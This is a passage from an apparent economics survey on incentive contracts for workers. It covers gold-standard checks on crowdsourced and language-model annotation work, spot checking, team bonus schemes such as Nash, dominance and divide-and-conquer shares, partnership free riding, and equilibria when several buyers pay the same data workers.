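Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that both makes workers skip at the right cut-off and pays the minimum to anyone who gets every attempted gold standard question wrong. On yes-or-no questions, someone who answers at random earns 10 cents on average under this rule, compared with 40 cents under a rule that adds up rewards and has the same maximum and cut-off.

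This solves a different problem from the squared-error contract. Shah and Zhou's workers have fixed levels of confidence and no cost of effort, so the theorem covers admitting ignorance, not how hard anyone will work. The rule should still reward care. If a worker who answers every question raises his accuracy from 80% to 90%, his expected pay rises from 41 cents to 58, compared with 64 cents to 72 under the additive rule. But the buyer can't get any level of effort she likes by adjusting a slope, and she has no fixed transfer to take back the worker's surplus.

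Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They ran nine tasks, including image labelling and speech transcription, with 35 workers per task under each of three payment schemes. The error rate among attempted questions was much lower under the rule than under a fixed payment per correct answer, at a similar or lower cost. In the five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes among several workers also usually had fewer errors under the rule, in many cases less than half as many.

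The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the payment, because workers on the standard scheme had no option to skip. Shah and Zhou call the experiment preliminary and don't expect moderate changes in the payment amounts to alter the results much, since workers encountered each scheme only briefly and for little money.

### Known answers in training data for language models

Companies that train language models pay people to compare or write answers, and many of these tasks have no clearly correct result. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract with a base salary and a bonus. The company estimates how careful an annotator is from his responses to n questions whose answers it already knows, and pays the bonus if the estimate passes a test.

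With a risk-neutral annotator, one question would be enough in theory. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators are risk averse, so luck in the test makes the contract more expensive. If annotators didn't adjust their effort, the randomness in the result would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n. But a more reliable test also lets them work closer to the pass mark without losing the bonus, so in the worst case the company's shortfall from the first best shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n·log n). At that rate, going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the shortfall by a little under 60%.

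Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of test questions, up to about a hundred. Each should have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work, so that annotators can't be careful only on the test questions. To find suitable questions, they used a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's most confident 10% of predictions matched the human choice more than 90% of the time.

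They then tried such questions on 90 annotators. Those who got all of them right were more accurate on the remaining work than those who missed at least one. The difference was smaller when the test questions were obvious instructions, such as "Please select the first option". This is evidence that realistic questions are better at identifying careful annotators, but it doesn't show that a bonus based on them makes anyone more careful.

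### How many answers to check

Known answers are often expensive, so a buyer may want to check only a small share of the work. In the squared-error example, if she checks one report in ten and pays the fixed transfer for the rest, the slope has to rise from 2 to 20 to keep effort at 2.08. The worker's expected pay stays the same, but if the buyer checks his report, he owes her almost 7 on average, even though he worked as hard as she wanted.

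In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied this kind of scheme for students who grade one another's essays. A teaching assistant regrades some of the essays. A student's reward depends on agreement with the assistant for those essays and is flat for the rest. Because no student's reward depends on another's grades, careful and honest grading can be a dominant strategy.

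An alternative is to also reward students for agreeing with one another on the essays that the assistant doesn't regrade. Gao and colleagues prove that the simpler scheme, without this reward, needs fewer checks than a large set of schemes that combine the two, even though the combined schemes seem to use more information. Students who all grade by length, for instance, will agree with one another without reading the essays, so the checks have to be frequent enough to outweigh what they could earn that way.

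Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the general conclusion that comparing workers with their peers makes things worse. They rate a peer-based scheme by the share of tasks a buyer would have to check to motivate workers equally well. They cite earlier simulations in which peer-based scores did about as well as checking 20% of tasks, provided that workers were already making a reasonable effort. But the two papers study different problems. Gao and colleagues look for the fewest checks that secure good work, and they require the peer-based schemes they consider to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone. Xu and colleagues assume honest reports and compare the cost of sustaining a given effort in equilibrium. They also require payments to be non-negative, so harsh penalties can't make up for rare checks.

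*Deep Bayesian Trust* (2018) combines the two approaches. The buyer tests a small number of workers on questions whose answers she knows, and this number doesn't grow with the size of the workforce. She then uses their answers to other questions to grade more workers, whose answers help to grade the next group. The paper proves a form of dominance for high-quality work.

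## Paying a team from a shared outcome

The squared-error contract works because each worker hands in a separate report. Many teams produce only one result, such as a product launch or a court case. The principal then has to base every member's pay on that result, and a member's gain from working can depend on who else works.

### The Nash share and the dominance share

Suppose a project is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Each agent either works, at a cost of k, or shirks at no cost. He receives a share a of that value if the project succeeds. Payments can't be negative and there is no fixed transfer, so he gets nothing if the project fails.

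Let m be the agent's marginal contribution, the amount by which his work raises the chance of success. Working raises his expected pay by a·m, so he works if a·m is at least k. The lowest share that makes him work is therefore

a = k/m

Because m can depend on what the others do, this formula gives two important shares:

- The Nash share uses the value of m when everyone else on the chosen team works. It makes working a best response to a team that works.
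- The dominance share uses the smallest value of m over all combinations of the others' choices. It makes working a best response to anything they do.

The figures below leave out the tiny increase that settles the agent's indifference at these shares.

If the agents are substitutes, m is smallest when everyone else works. The two shares are then equal if the principal wants every agent who has a share to work. Suppose two agents each have an effort cost of 0.06, and the chance of success is 0 if neither works, 0.5 if one does and 0.8 if both do. An agent adds 0.5 if his colleague shirks and 0.3 if his colleague works. Each agent's share is therefore 0.06/0.3 = 0.2, and the principal keeps 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 on average. Giving one agent a share of 0.12 and the other nothing would leave her only 0.44.

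If the agents are complements, m is smallest when the others shirk, so the Nash and dominance shares differ. Suppose there are two agents, effort costs each of them 0.1, and the chance of success is 0.2 if neither works, 0.4 if one works and 0.9 if both work. An agent then adds 0.5 to the chance of success if his colleague works, but only 0.2 if his colleague shirks. His Nash share is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and his dominance share is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

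| Shares | What the agents do | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both shirk | 0.2 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | Both work or both shirk | 0.54 or 0.12 |
| 0.5 and 0.2 | Both work | 0.27 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Both work | 0 |

To make work a dominant strategy for both agents, the principal must give away the whole prize, so she would do better to offer no contract. Equal shares that make both agents working a Nash equilibrium could earn her 0.54, but both agents shirking is also an equilibrium, because an agent who worked alone would gain 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in expected pay, less than his cost of working.

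The unequal shares in the third row rule out that equilibrium. The agent with a share of 0.5 works whatever his colleague does. The other agent knows this, so a share of 0.2 is enough to make him work too. The principal gets half of what equal Nash shares would earn her if both agents worked. If she thinks there is more than about a 36% chance that they will settle on working, equal Nash shares earn her more on average than the unequal ones.

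The total surplus is 0.7 whenever both agents work, so making work a dominant strategy only shifts surplus from the principal to the agents, as a larger limited-liability rent. If the agents could pay fees, the principal could give each a share of 0.5, charge each 0.35, and keep the full 0.7. As with the squared-error contract, each agent would then have to trust his colleague to work before signing, because he would lose 0.25 if his colleague shirked.

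### Unequal pay for equal agents

*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024) sets out the general version of the unequal contract, which Winter first published in 2004. The contract pays one agent enough to work even if nobody else does, the next enough to work if one other agent does, and so on until the last agent, who gets only his Nash share.

In one of Winter's settings, a project succeeds only if three agents each complete a task. An agent who works completes his task for certain, and one who shirks completes it half of the time. If working costs 1, the bonuses for success are 8, 4 and 2, which total 14. The total would be 6 for equal bonuses that make it a Nash equilibrium for all three to work, and 24 for bonuses that make working a dominant strategy for each of them.

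Winter proves that the cheapest contracts of this type pay every agent differently if and only if the technology has increasing returns, meaning that each additional worker adds more than the last. Tiny differences in cost can determine which agent gets which payment. With costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the agent with the lowest cost gets 8 and the one with the highest gets about 2. The lowest-cost agent gets the largest markup over cost because that markup adds least to total pay when it applies to the smallest cost.

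Unequal bonuses protect only against the danger that agents who can't coordinate will all shirk. Winter shows that equal Nash bonuses are enough if the agents can make a joint decision and stick to it. In the two-agent example, with shares of 0.2, each agent expects 0.08 if both work and 0.04 if both shirk, so they would agree to work. Glover's division managers would have agreed to shirk if they had talked, because both preferred the equilibrium in which they shirked.

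Letting agents act in sequence also helps if each can see what earlier agents did. Suppose the second agent in the example has a share of 0.2 and works only if the first agent did. By working, the first agent then raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.9, so a share of 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, is enough for him. The principal keeps 0.59, more than she could get from equal Nash shares. She would do better still by giving both jobs to one person. His total effort cost would be 0.2, so he would need a share of only 0.29, leaving her 0.64.

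Economists call this step-by-step approach "divide and conquer" and use it for many problems besides hidden effort. Suppose joining a platform is worth 10 to each of two firms if both join, and nothing if only one does. If the platform charges each firm slightly less than 10, both might join, but both might also stay out because each expects the other to. The platform can instead pay one firm a small amount to join and charge the other almost 10. It earns about half of what it would if both firms joined and paid almost 10, but both firms do join.

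*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) examines what a principal loses if she can't steer agents to her preferred equilibrium, or if she can't offer them different contracts. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) shows how to order agents in a large class of problems. In a network, the order depends on how much an agent values his connections relative to how much he matters to the people connected to him, not on how many connections he has.

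Chan also proves that divide-and-conquer offers are best under a wide range of pessimistic assumptions about which equilibrium agents will play. The mildest of these, for two agents with two choices each, is that they play the equilibrium that is safer when each is unsure what the other will do. This result doesn't apply directly to hidden effort, because Chan's principal can see the actions she pays for. In the example with complements, a share of about 0.29 makes working the better choice for an agent who thinks his colleague is equally likely to work or shirk. Two such shares cost 0.57, compared with 0.7 for Winter's contract, so a principal who trusted agents to play the safer equilibrium would choose equal shares.

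### When agents are neither substitutes nor complements

Marginal contributions can also fall and then rise. *Unique Implementation in Team Production* (Wu, 2024) gives an example with three interchangeable workers, each with an effort cost of 0.5. One worker brings the chance of success to 1/2. A second adds 1/6, because two people often deadlock. A third adds 1/3 by breaking ties.

The Nash bonus is 0.5 ÷ 1/3 = 1.5. If the principal offers all three workers 1.5, there are three equilibria in which one person works and the other two free-ride. Nobody working is not an equilibrium, because the first worker adds so much. To eliminate the three free-riding equilibria, the principal has to raise two of the bonuses to 3, which increases the total from 4.5 to 7.5. Making work dominant for everyone would cost 9. The marginal contribution is smallest when exactly one colleague works, so a designer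 who checked only the cases in which all or none of the others work would set the dominance bonus too low.

In Wu's example, the bonuses that leave only one Nash equilibrium are also high enough for workers to find it by reasoning step by step about one another. But suppose one of the three workers is a manager who achieves little alone but a lot with a subordinate. Bonuses of just over 2 each then leave a unique Nash equilibrium in which all three work. If the workers only rule out choices that could never be sensible, the principal has to pay a total of about 7 instead of 6 to get the same result. Wu suggests that this more cautious standard suits people who have never worked together.

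### Keeping the shares private

Winter's contract is expensive because one agent has to be paid enough to work even if no one else does. In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (2020), Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport found that the principal can pay less if agents don't know one another's bonuses.

In the example with complements, suppose the principal sets the first agent's share at random, to either 0.5 or 0.2 with equal probability. Only the first agent learns which share he got, but the second agent knows the odds.

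1. If the first agent gets 0.5, he works whatever his colleague does.
2. The second agent therefore knows that there is at least a 50% chance that his colleague will work. His marginal contribution is then at least 0.35 on average, so a share of 0.1/0.35, or 0.286, is enough to make him work.
3. If the first agent gets 0.2, he works too, because he can predict that the second agent will.

The shares add up to 0.64 on average instead of 0.7, and the principal's profit rises from 0.27 to 0.33.

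The principal can do better by making both agents uncertain. Suppose she draws a number from 1 to 10, gives it to one agent chosen at random, and gives the other agent the next higher number. Each agent learns only his own number. An agent with number 1 gets a share of 0.5, an agent with number 11 gets 0.2, and an agent with any other number gets 0.286. The agent with number 1 always works. An agent with number 2 thinks it equally likely that his colleague has number 1 or number 3, so he works as well, and the same reasoning applies to each number up to 11. An agent's share is 0.286 nine times out of ten. The principal's expected profit is 0.37, and drawing from a longer list of numbers brings it close to 0.39.

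Halac and colleagues prove that no other private scheme of bonuses for success can guarantee effort for less, and that the best scheme treats identical agents the same. So the unequal pay in Winter's contract comes from requiring everyone's terms to be public. When agents' effort costs differ, those with lower costs still get a larger markup, but an agent is certain to rank below another only if his cost is sufficiently higher.

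The saving disappears if agents can prove to one another what their contracts say. Halac and colleagues suggest this is one reason many American employers forbid staff to discuss pay. The principal also has to commit to the lottery. A high share for one agent reassures his colleague only if the colleague has reason to believe it exists. In *Private contracting with externalities*, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017) found that when offers are private, divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium if an agent who receives a surprising offer doesn't change his view of what the others were offered.

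### Bonuses and options that nobody uses

Two recent proposals guarantee effort with payments barely above the Nash shares. Both add a contract clause that should never be triggered.

In *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams* (Park and Song, 2025), the principal offers each agent a bonus for proving that a colleague shirked. An agent can check on his colleague at a small cost, and the check sometimes turns up evidence. The principal pays the bonus only if the project succeeds, so an agent who expects to claim it also has a reason to work.

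Suppose each agent in the example has a share of 0.21. Checking costs 0.01 and exposes a shirker half the time, and the reporting bonus is 0.8. If an agent believes his colleague is shirking, working and checking gives him 0.4 × (0.21 + 0.4) − 0.11, or about 0.13, while shirking without checking gives him 0.04. If he believes his colleague is working, he does best to work without checking. Shirking isn't the best choice under any belief he could hold. Both agents therefore work without checking, and the principal keeps 0.58 × 0.9, or about 0.52.

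An agent's expectations about his colleague affect only his decision to check, so this scheme is nearly as good as dominance for inducing effort. But the principal must convince the agents that she would pay the bonus, even though she would owe 1.22 on a prize worth 1 if one agent reported the other and the project succeeded. Shirking must also leave evidence that a colleague can find. If the principal paid the bonus after failures too, an agent who expected his colleague to shirk could check on him and collect the bonus without working.

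Yuan (2026), in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, replaces monitoring with a public choice. For the same two agents, the contract could let the first agent choose between "collaborate", which gives each a share of 0.21, and "monopolize", which gives him 0.43 and his colleague nothing. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. If the first agent monopolizes, his colleague shirks. He does best to shirk too and expects 0.2 × 0.43 = 0.086.
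2. If he collaborates and then shirks, he can expect at most 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.084. An agent who intends to shirk would therefore monopolize.
3. When his colleague sees him collaborate, the colleague concludes that he will work, and works too.
4. Collaborating and working therefore gives him 0.9 × 0.21 − 0.1 = 0.089, which beats monopolizing.

The principal again keeps 0.52, and pay is equal and public. For larger teams, Yuan lets every agent except the lowest-ranked choose whether to monopolize. If several do, the highest-ranked of them gets the large share.

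This contract requires more of the agents than Park and Song's. Yuan acknowledges that it doesn't eliminate every Nash equilibrium. The first agent could still monopolize because he expects his colleague to shirk if he collaborates. That outcome disappears only if his colleague interprets the choice to collaborate as a sign of his intentions. That signal also depends on the tiny differences between 0.084, 0.086 and 0.089. If the principal raised the collaborative shares to 0.25, she could set a monopoly share that leaves differences of about 0.012 on each side and still keep 0.45.

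### Hiring agents one at a time

When agents' efforts are substitutes, dominance comes at no extra cost with a fixed team. This changes if the principal has to hire agents as they turn up. *Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, posted in August 2026) studies a principal who knows how likely each agent is to be available but finds out whether he is only when his turn comes. She must immediately offer him a share, which she can't change later.

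A "safe" hiring policy gives every hired agent at least his Nash share for the final team. When agents are substitutes, this makes working weakly dominant for each of them, so an agent can decide without waiting to see who else joins. A general policy lets agents decide after all the offers are out, and it may leave some of them with a share but no reason to work.

A small example shows why tolerating free riders can pay. The project succeeds with the probability that the better of two working agents provides:

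| | Chance of being available | Chance of success if he works | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Agent 2 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |

Agent 1 arrives first but adds nothing once agent 2 works, so the principal can't hire both under a safe policy. The principal can either give agent 1 a share of 0.1 and make 0.09, or wait for agent 2 and also make 0.09 on average. Under a general policy, the principal gives agent 1 the same share and, if agent 2 appears, offers 0.22 to agent 2. Agent 2 then works, and agent 1 collects his share for doing nothing. The principal's expected profit is about 0.15. As agent 2 becomes less likely to appear and the other numbers shrink accordingly, the profit from the general policy approaches twice the profit from the safe one.

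Dütting and colleagues prove that, for substitutes, some general policy always earns the principal at least a fixed fraction of what she could earn if she knew in advance who would be available. Under any safe policy, however, the worst-case shortfall grows without limit as the number of agents n increases, at least as fast as log n/(log log n)². This is because, after she hires an agent with a small contribution, a safe policy prevents her from hiring a later one whose work would make the first redundant.

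Under Dütting and colleagues' general policy for teams, the principal hires an agent who adds enough to those already hired, and gives him twice the share he would need if only they were working. Agents hired later may reduce his contribution so much that he shirks, but only if it falls below half of what it was when he was hired. The agents who do work therefore still provide at least half of what the whole hired team could. The fixed fraction that Dütting and colleagues prove is only 1/174, but this is a worst-case bound, so we can infer little from it about how the policy would do in an ordinary case.

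A three-agent counterexample shows that dominance under a safe policy also depends on the agents being substitutes. The team can follow one of two plans, and its chance of success is the higher of the two plans' chances. In the solo plan, agent 2 contributes 4/9 and the others contribute nothing. In the joint plan, agents 1 and 3 contribute 4/9 each and agent 2 contributes 1/9.

| | Cost | Share offered | Dominance share |
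|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2/27 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/72 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Agent 3 | 1/18 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The shares offered are the Nash shares, so the policy is safe. If all three agents work, the project succeeds for certain. But if agent 2 works and agent 3 doesn't, agent 1's work raises the chance of success only from 4/9 to 5/9, and he would need a share of 2/3 to make working worthwhile. Agent 3 is in a similar position if agent 1 shirks. Agent 2 working alone is therefore another equilibrium, with a success rate of 4/9. The principal can't afford to remove this equilibrium by making work dominant for everyone, because the dominance shares add up to more than 1.

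### Splitting a fixed budget

Sometimes agents have separate tasks and share only the money. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2024), in *Luce contracts*, consider a principal with a fixed budget that she can use only to pay the agents. They prove that the best contract always pays out the entire budget if anyone succeeds and never pays an agent who fails. She can do this with a Luce contract, which divides the budget among the successful agents in proportion to preset weights. The contract can also rank agents, so that some are paid only if everyone ranked above them fails.

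Suppose two agents share a budget of 1 with equal weights, and succeeding with probability x costs an agent x². If his colleague succeeds with probability z, his expected payment for succeeding is 1 − z/2, so he chooses x = 0.5 − z/4. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0.4. If each success instead earned a fixed payment of 0.5, the most the budget could cover when both succeed, each agent would choose only 0.25.

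Unlike the Luce contract, the fixed payment gives each agent a dominant strategy. If the principal had more money available, she could pay 0.8 for each success. Both agents would then choose 0.4, whatever they expected the other to do. She would pay 0.64 on average, the same as under the Luce contract, but she would have to pay 1.6 when both agents succeeded, whereas the Luce contract never requires more than 1.

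A Luce contract doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium. Goel and Hann-Caruthers assume that the agents play whichever equilibrium the principal likes best. They also note that every contract has only one equilibrium if the budget is small enough and costs rise steeply enough.

### Sharing the whole output

A partnership has no outside principal, and its members divide everything they produce. Holmstrom (1982) showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that free riding is then unavoidable, because no rule that always divides the whole output among the partners makes efficient efforts a Nash equilibrium.

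The proof is short if each partner's pay changes smoothly with output. Effort is efficient when each partner's cost of producing one more unit of output is exactly 1. A partner will choose that level of effort only if he receives the whole extra unit, but two or more partners can't each receive all of it.

Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, points out that this argument doesn't cover rules with jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. A more general argument covers these rules too. Suppose any partner can secretly work slightly less and reduce output by a small amount d. At the efficient efforts, this saves him about d in effort cost, so to deter him, his pay must fall by about d when output does. Nobody can tell which partner was responsible, so the pay of all n partners must fall by about d each, or n·d in total. But total pay equals output, so it falls only by d, which is too little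 to deter every partner.

When output is the sum of the partners' efforts, equal division does give each a dominant strategy, but his dominant effort is too low. If effort costs e²/2, the efficient effort is 1, but a partner who keeps 1/n of what he adds chooses 1/n:

| Partners | Effort of each | Surplus as a share of the first best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 19% |

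Holmstrom concluded that a principal is useful because she can break the link between output and total pay. With two partners, she could pay each of them y − 1, where y is output. Each partner then keeps everything he adds to output, so an effort of 1 is dominant. Output is 2, each partner gets 1, and nothing is left over. If output falls to 1.9, each gets 0.9 and the principal keeps the remaining 0.1. If it rises to 2.1, she has to add 0.1. She profits when output is below 2, which gives her a reason to sabotage the team. The partners must also be able to pay her if output drops below 1.

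With a group penalty, the principal doesn't lose money when output is high. She could pay each partner 1 if output reaches 2, and otherwise keep everything. It is then an equilibrium for both partners to choose the efficient effort of 1. But it is also an equilibrium for both to do nothing, because reaching the target alone would cost a partner 2, more than the payment of 1. There are also equilibria in which one partner makes up for the other, such as efforts of 1.3 and 0.7. The principal therefore again has the problem of predicting what the partners will do.

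### Linear shares when the team has unknown options

Simple profit sharing looks better if the designer doesn't know everything the team could do. In *Robust Incentives for Teams*, Dai and Toikka (2022) judge each contract by its worst case, as Carroll did for a single agent. They find that a good contract must align the agents' interests, so that whatever benefits one benefits all. If the agents must divide the whole output among themselves, each should get a fixed percentage. A linear contract also gives the highest guaranteed payoff to an outside principal who keeps the rest of the output.

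A short calculation shows how linear shares can provide a guarantee. Let two agents have shares a₁ and a₂ and effort costs k₁ and k₂, and consider the quantity

expected output − k₁/a₁ − k₂/a₂

When one agent changes his action, his utility changes by his share times the change in this quantity. If the agents' actions make the quantity as large as possible, neither can gain by changing his own, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. Whatever unknown actions exist, the maximum can't be lower than the value at the known actions. If those yield an expected output of Y, there is always an equilibrium with an expected output of at least Y − k₁/a₁ − k₂/a₂, of which the principal keeps 1 − a₁ − a₂. With the best choice of shares, she is left with at least

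(√Y − √k₁ − √k₂)²

provided that √Y is larger than √k₁ + √k₂. This extends the single-agent formula from Carroll's argument. Dai and Toikka likewise find that a positive guarantee exists only if the known technology is productive enough, and that free riding remains.

Each additional agent subtracts another square root, which can change how many agents the principal should hire. The two substitutes from the start of the section each have a cost of 0.06. Paying both guarantees her 0.16, while paying only one guarantees her 0.21, even though expected output falls from 0.8 to 0.5. She preferred to hire both when she knew all their options. The guarantee also requires the agents to play the right equilibrium, because the unknown actions may create worse ones.

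## When several buyers pay the same agents

A worker who has measured the pollution on one street can send the same reading to any number of buyers with almost no extra effort. Economists call goods with this property non-rivalrous. If two buyers pay the same workers, each benefits from the care the other pays for, so each would like the other to pay more.

In the two-stage game that Wadhwa and Dong study, the buyers all set their contracts at the same time, before the workers choose their efforts. Suppose two buyers offer squared-error contracts to the five workers from the earlier example, and both check each report against the average of the other four. With subscripts for the two buyers, a worker's expected utility is

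c₁ + c₂ − (a₁ + a₂)·E(y − m)² − e

The agent's best effort depends only on the total slope, a₁ + a₂, and he still has a unique dominant strategy. If the slopes are 1.2 and 0.8, he responds as he would to one buyer with a slope of 2, with an effort of 2.08 and a variance of 0.5. Both buyers get data of this quality, whatever each pays. Westenbroek and colleagues point out that he has no reason to send a noisier reading to the buyer with the lower slope, because added noise would only reduce his pay.

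### How infinitely many equilibria arise

Wadhwa and Dong put three conditions on the contracts. Each worker must have a unique dominant effort, his total expected pay must cover the cost of that effort, and no buyer's expected payment to him may be negative. The buyers are in equilibrium if none of them can lower her expected cost by changing her own contracts within these conditions. The argument then has five steps:

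1. The slopes alone determine the workers' efforts, and therefore the expected penalties.
2. In equilibrium, each worker's total expected pay exactly equals his effort cost. If it were higher, a buyer could lower her fixed transfer without losing him.
3. The fixed transfers to a worker must therefore add up to his effort cost plus his expected penalties.
4. Each buyer pays whatever the others leave unpaid. Moving a dollar of fixed transfer from one buyer to another changes what they pay, but not which slopes are best for them.
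5. If one division of the fixed transfers is an equilibrium, so is every other division with the same total and no negative expected payments.

In the second step, Wadhwa and Dong's proof lets any buyer make the cut, but a buyer whose expected payment is already zero can't lower it. Effort cost is never negative, so if a worker's expected total payment exceeds his effort cost, at least one buyer's expected payment must be positive. That buyer can cut her transfer by the worker's surplus or by her own expected payment, whichever is smaller. This saves her money without changing anyone's effort, so the original contracts were not an equilibrium. Wadhwa and Dong's proof omits this argument, but Westenbroek and colleagues had included it in their 2019 paper.

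In the example, the expected squared gap is 0.625, so a worker's expected penalties are 0.75 from buyer 1 and 0.50 from buyer 2. The two transfers must add up to 3.33:

| Who pays | c₁ | c₂ | Buyer 1's expected payment | Buyer 2's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 pays everything | 2.83 | 0.50 | 2.08 | 0 |
| In proportion to the slopes | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Equal payments | 1.79 | 1.54 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
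| Buyer 2 pays everything | 0.75 | 2.58 | 0 | 2.08 |

With the slopes fixed, every row is an equilibrium, and so is every division in between, because a buyer who raised her transfer would pay more for the same data and one who lowered hers would lose the worker.

Since the buyers choose at the same time, they could easily fail to coordinate. If each buyer expects the other to pay everything, they offer transfers of 0.75 and 0.50. The worker would lose 2.08 on average by accepting both contracts, so he refuses. If each buyer expects to pay everything herself, the worker gets twice his effort cost.

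### Two ways of selecting an equilibrium

Game theorists often deal with multiple equilibria by adding a stricter condition. Wadhwa and Dong show that two standard conditions don't help here.

In a variational equilibrium, no small joint change to the contracts lowers the sum of the buyers' costs, where each buyer counts only the effect of her own changes. Shifting a dollar of fixed transfer between two buyers raises one buyer's cost by a dollar and lowers the other's by a dollar, so the sum stays the same. Therefore, if one division of the fixed transfers among the buyers satisfies this condition, every division does.

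A normalised equilibrium requires the amounts that buyers would each save if a shared constraint were slightly looser to be in a ratio chosen in advance. If a worker were willing to accept a dollar less, any buyer who pays him a positive amount could save exactly a dollar. Every division in which both buyers pay something therefore meets this requirement if the chosen ratio is one to one, and none of them does if it is anything else.

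### Why the workers take too much care

The buyers also have to choose their slopes. Westenbroek and colleagues derive a buyer's best slope for a worker as the sum of two parts. The first is the value she puts on reducing his variance by one unit. The second arises because his report helps the other buyers to check his colleagues. In the five-worker example, if v₁ and v₂ are the two buyers' values, the slopes satisfy

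a₁ = v₁ + a₂/4 and a₂ = v₂ + a₁/4

Slopes of 1.2 and 0.8 are therefore right for buyers with values of 1 and 0.5. These slopes total 2, but the efficient total is the sum of the values, 1.5, so the workers are more careful than is efficient.

Suppose buyer 1 raises her slope enough to reduce one worker's variance by 0.1. This is worth 0.10 to her and 0.05 to buyer 2. It also reduces that worker's penalty under buyer 2's contract by 0.08, and his colleagues' penalties by a total of 0.02, because their benchmarks become more accurate. Buyer 2 therefore pays the workers 0.10 more, and buyer 1 can cut her own transfers by that amount. Before the cost of the extra effort, buyer 1 gains 0.20 and buyer 2 loses 0.05, so together they gain only 0.15.

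The effect grows with the number of buyers. Suppose their combined value stays at 1.5, and count both the cost of estimation error to all the buyers and the cost of effort to all the workers:

| Buyers | Total slope | Effort of each worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.79 | 13.96 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.08 | 14.15 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.48 | 14.92 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.18 | 17.14 |
| 5 | No equilibrium | | |

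With five buyers, every increase in the slopes gives the buyers a reason to raise them again by at least as much, so the slopes never reach an equilibrium. In this example, an equilibrium exists only if there are fewer buyers than workers.

Westenbroek and colleagues prove the general result that there are either infinitely many equilibria or none. It requires that:

- workers can exert unlimited effort;
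- each buyer gains from better data from each worker, even after allowing for the help it gives her competitors;
- the buyers' combined value for each worker's accuracy is high enough to make him exert some effort.

Whether an equilibrium exists then depends only on how strongly the workers' payments are linked. The matrix of these links must have a spectral radius below 1. Making the data more valuable doesn't affect whether an equilibrium exists. All equilibria have the same slopes and efforts, and differ only in who pays.

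A cap on effort guarantees that an equilibrium exists. If no worker in the example can exert more than 3 units of effort, five buyers can settle on a total slope of 5.02, which is just enough to make every worker exert the full 3 units. There are still infinitely many equilibria, but with the cap their slopes can differ, and in some cases their efforts can too.

*Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026) restores the existence of equilibrium in another class of problems with several principals by allowing agents a small expected gain from deviating. The data market lacks an equilibrium for a different reason. The workers' incentives are exact at any slopes, but the buyers never settle on a set of slopes.

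Westenbroek and colleagues also show that when every buyer gains from every worker's accuracy and effort has no cap, an equilibrium is efficient if and only if no worker's pay depends on another worker's accuracy. The same condition applies with a cap if the efficient effort is below it. The squared-error contract almost always violates this condition because it compares workers with one another, and they prove that it always violates it when the buyers use linear regression.

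Buyers who check reports against known answers meet the condition. In the example, their slopes would be 1 and 0.5, and the workers would exert the efficient effort. But the buyers could still divide the fixed transfers in infinitely many ways.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Both models assume that a worker accepts every contract with a non-negative expected payment. A worker who can choose among the contracts may do better. If buyer 1 pays everything, the worker can refuse buyer 2's contract, cut his effort to 1.57 and keep 0.11. To prevent this, buyer 2 has to pay him at least 0.11 on average. By the same reasoning, buyer 1 has to pay at least 0.32. This rules out the extreme divisions of the payment between the buyers but leaves infinitely many others.

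The conditions also prevent a buyer from walking away. Suppose having no data would mean a loss of 12 for buyer 1 and 8 for buyer 2. In equilibrium, their losses from estimation error are 2.5 and 1.25, so buyer 1 would pay the five workers at most 9.5 and buyer 2 at most 6.75. Total pay is 10.4, so buyer 1 must pay between about 3.6 and 9.5. This narrows the range again but still doesn't determine a single payment.

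The assumption of free copying is essential. Westenbroek and colleagues extend the model to workers who sell to only some of the buyers. If each worker sells to one buyer, there is at most one equilibrium, and it is efficient given who sells to whom. If even one worker sells to two buyers, there are again either infinitely many equilibria or none.

The buyers must also know the workers' variance functions and how every other buyer will process the data. Westenbroek and colleagues call this a fairly strong assumption, since competitors are unlikely to share this information. Dropping the assumption would probably make coordination harder, because a buyer who doesn't know her competitors' slopes can't work out how large a transfer the workers need.

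### Settling who pays

Exclusive sale removes the ambiguity but duplicates work. If each buyer in the example hires five workers of her own, she sets the slope equal to her own value. The total cost of error and effort is then 20.4, compared with 14.15 when the buyers share workers.

Buyers can also give up the fixed transfer. Zuo shows that several principals who each pay the same agent a plain share of output can have a unique equilibrium, but that free-riding then reduces effort. In the earlier example with an effort cost of e²/2, a single buyer who couldn't charge a fee got an effort of 0.5 instead of the efficient 1. If several equal buyers share the same total benefit, two get an effort of 0.33 and four get 0.2. The surplus falls from 75% of the first best with one buyer to 56% with two and 36% with four. If two buyers value a unit of output at 0.8 and 0.2, and can't set negative slopes,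 the second pays nothing. This option isn't available with squared-error contracts, because without a fixed transfer they would only charge the worker.

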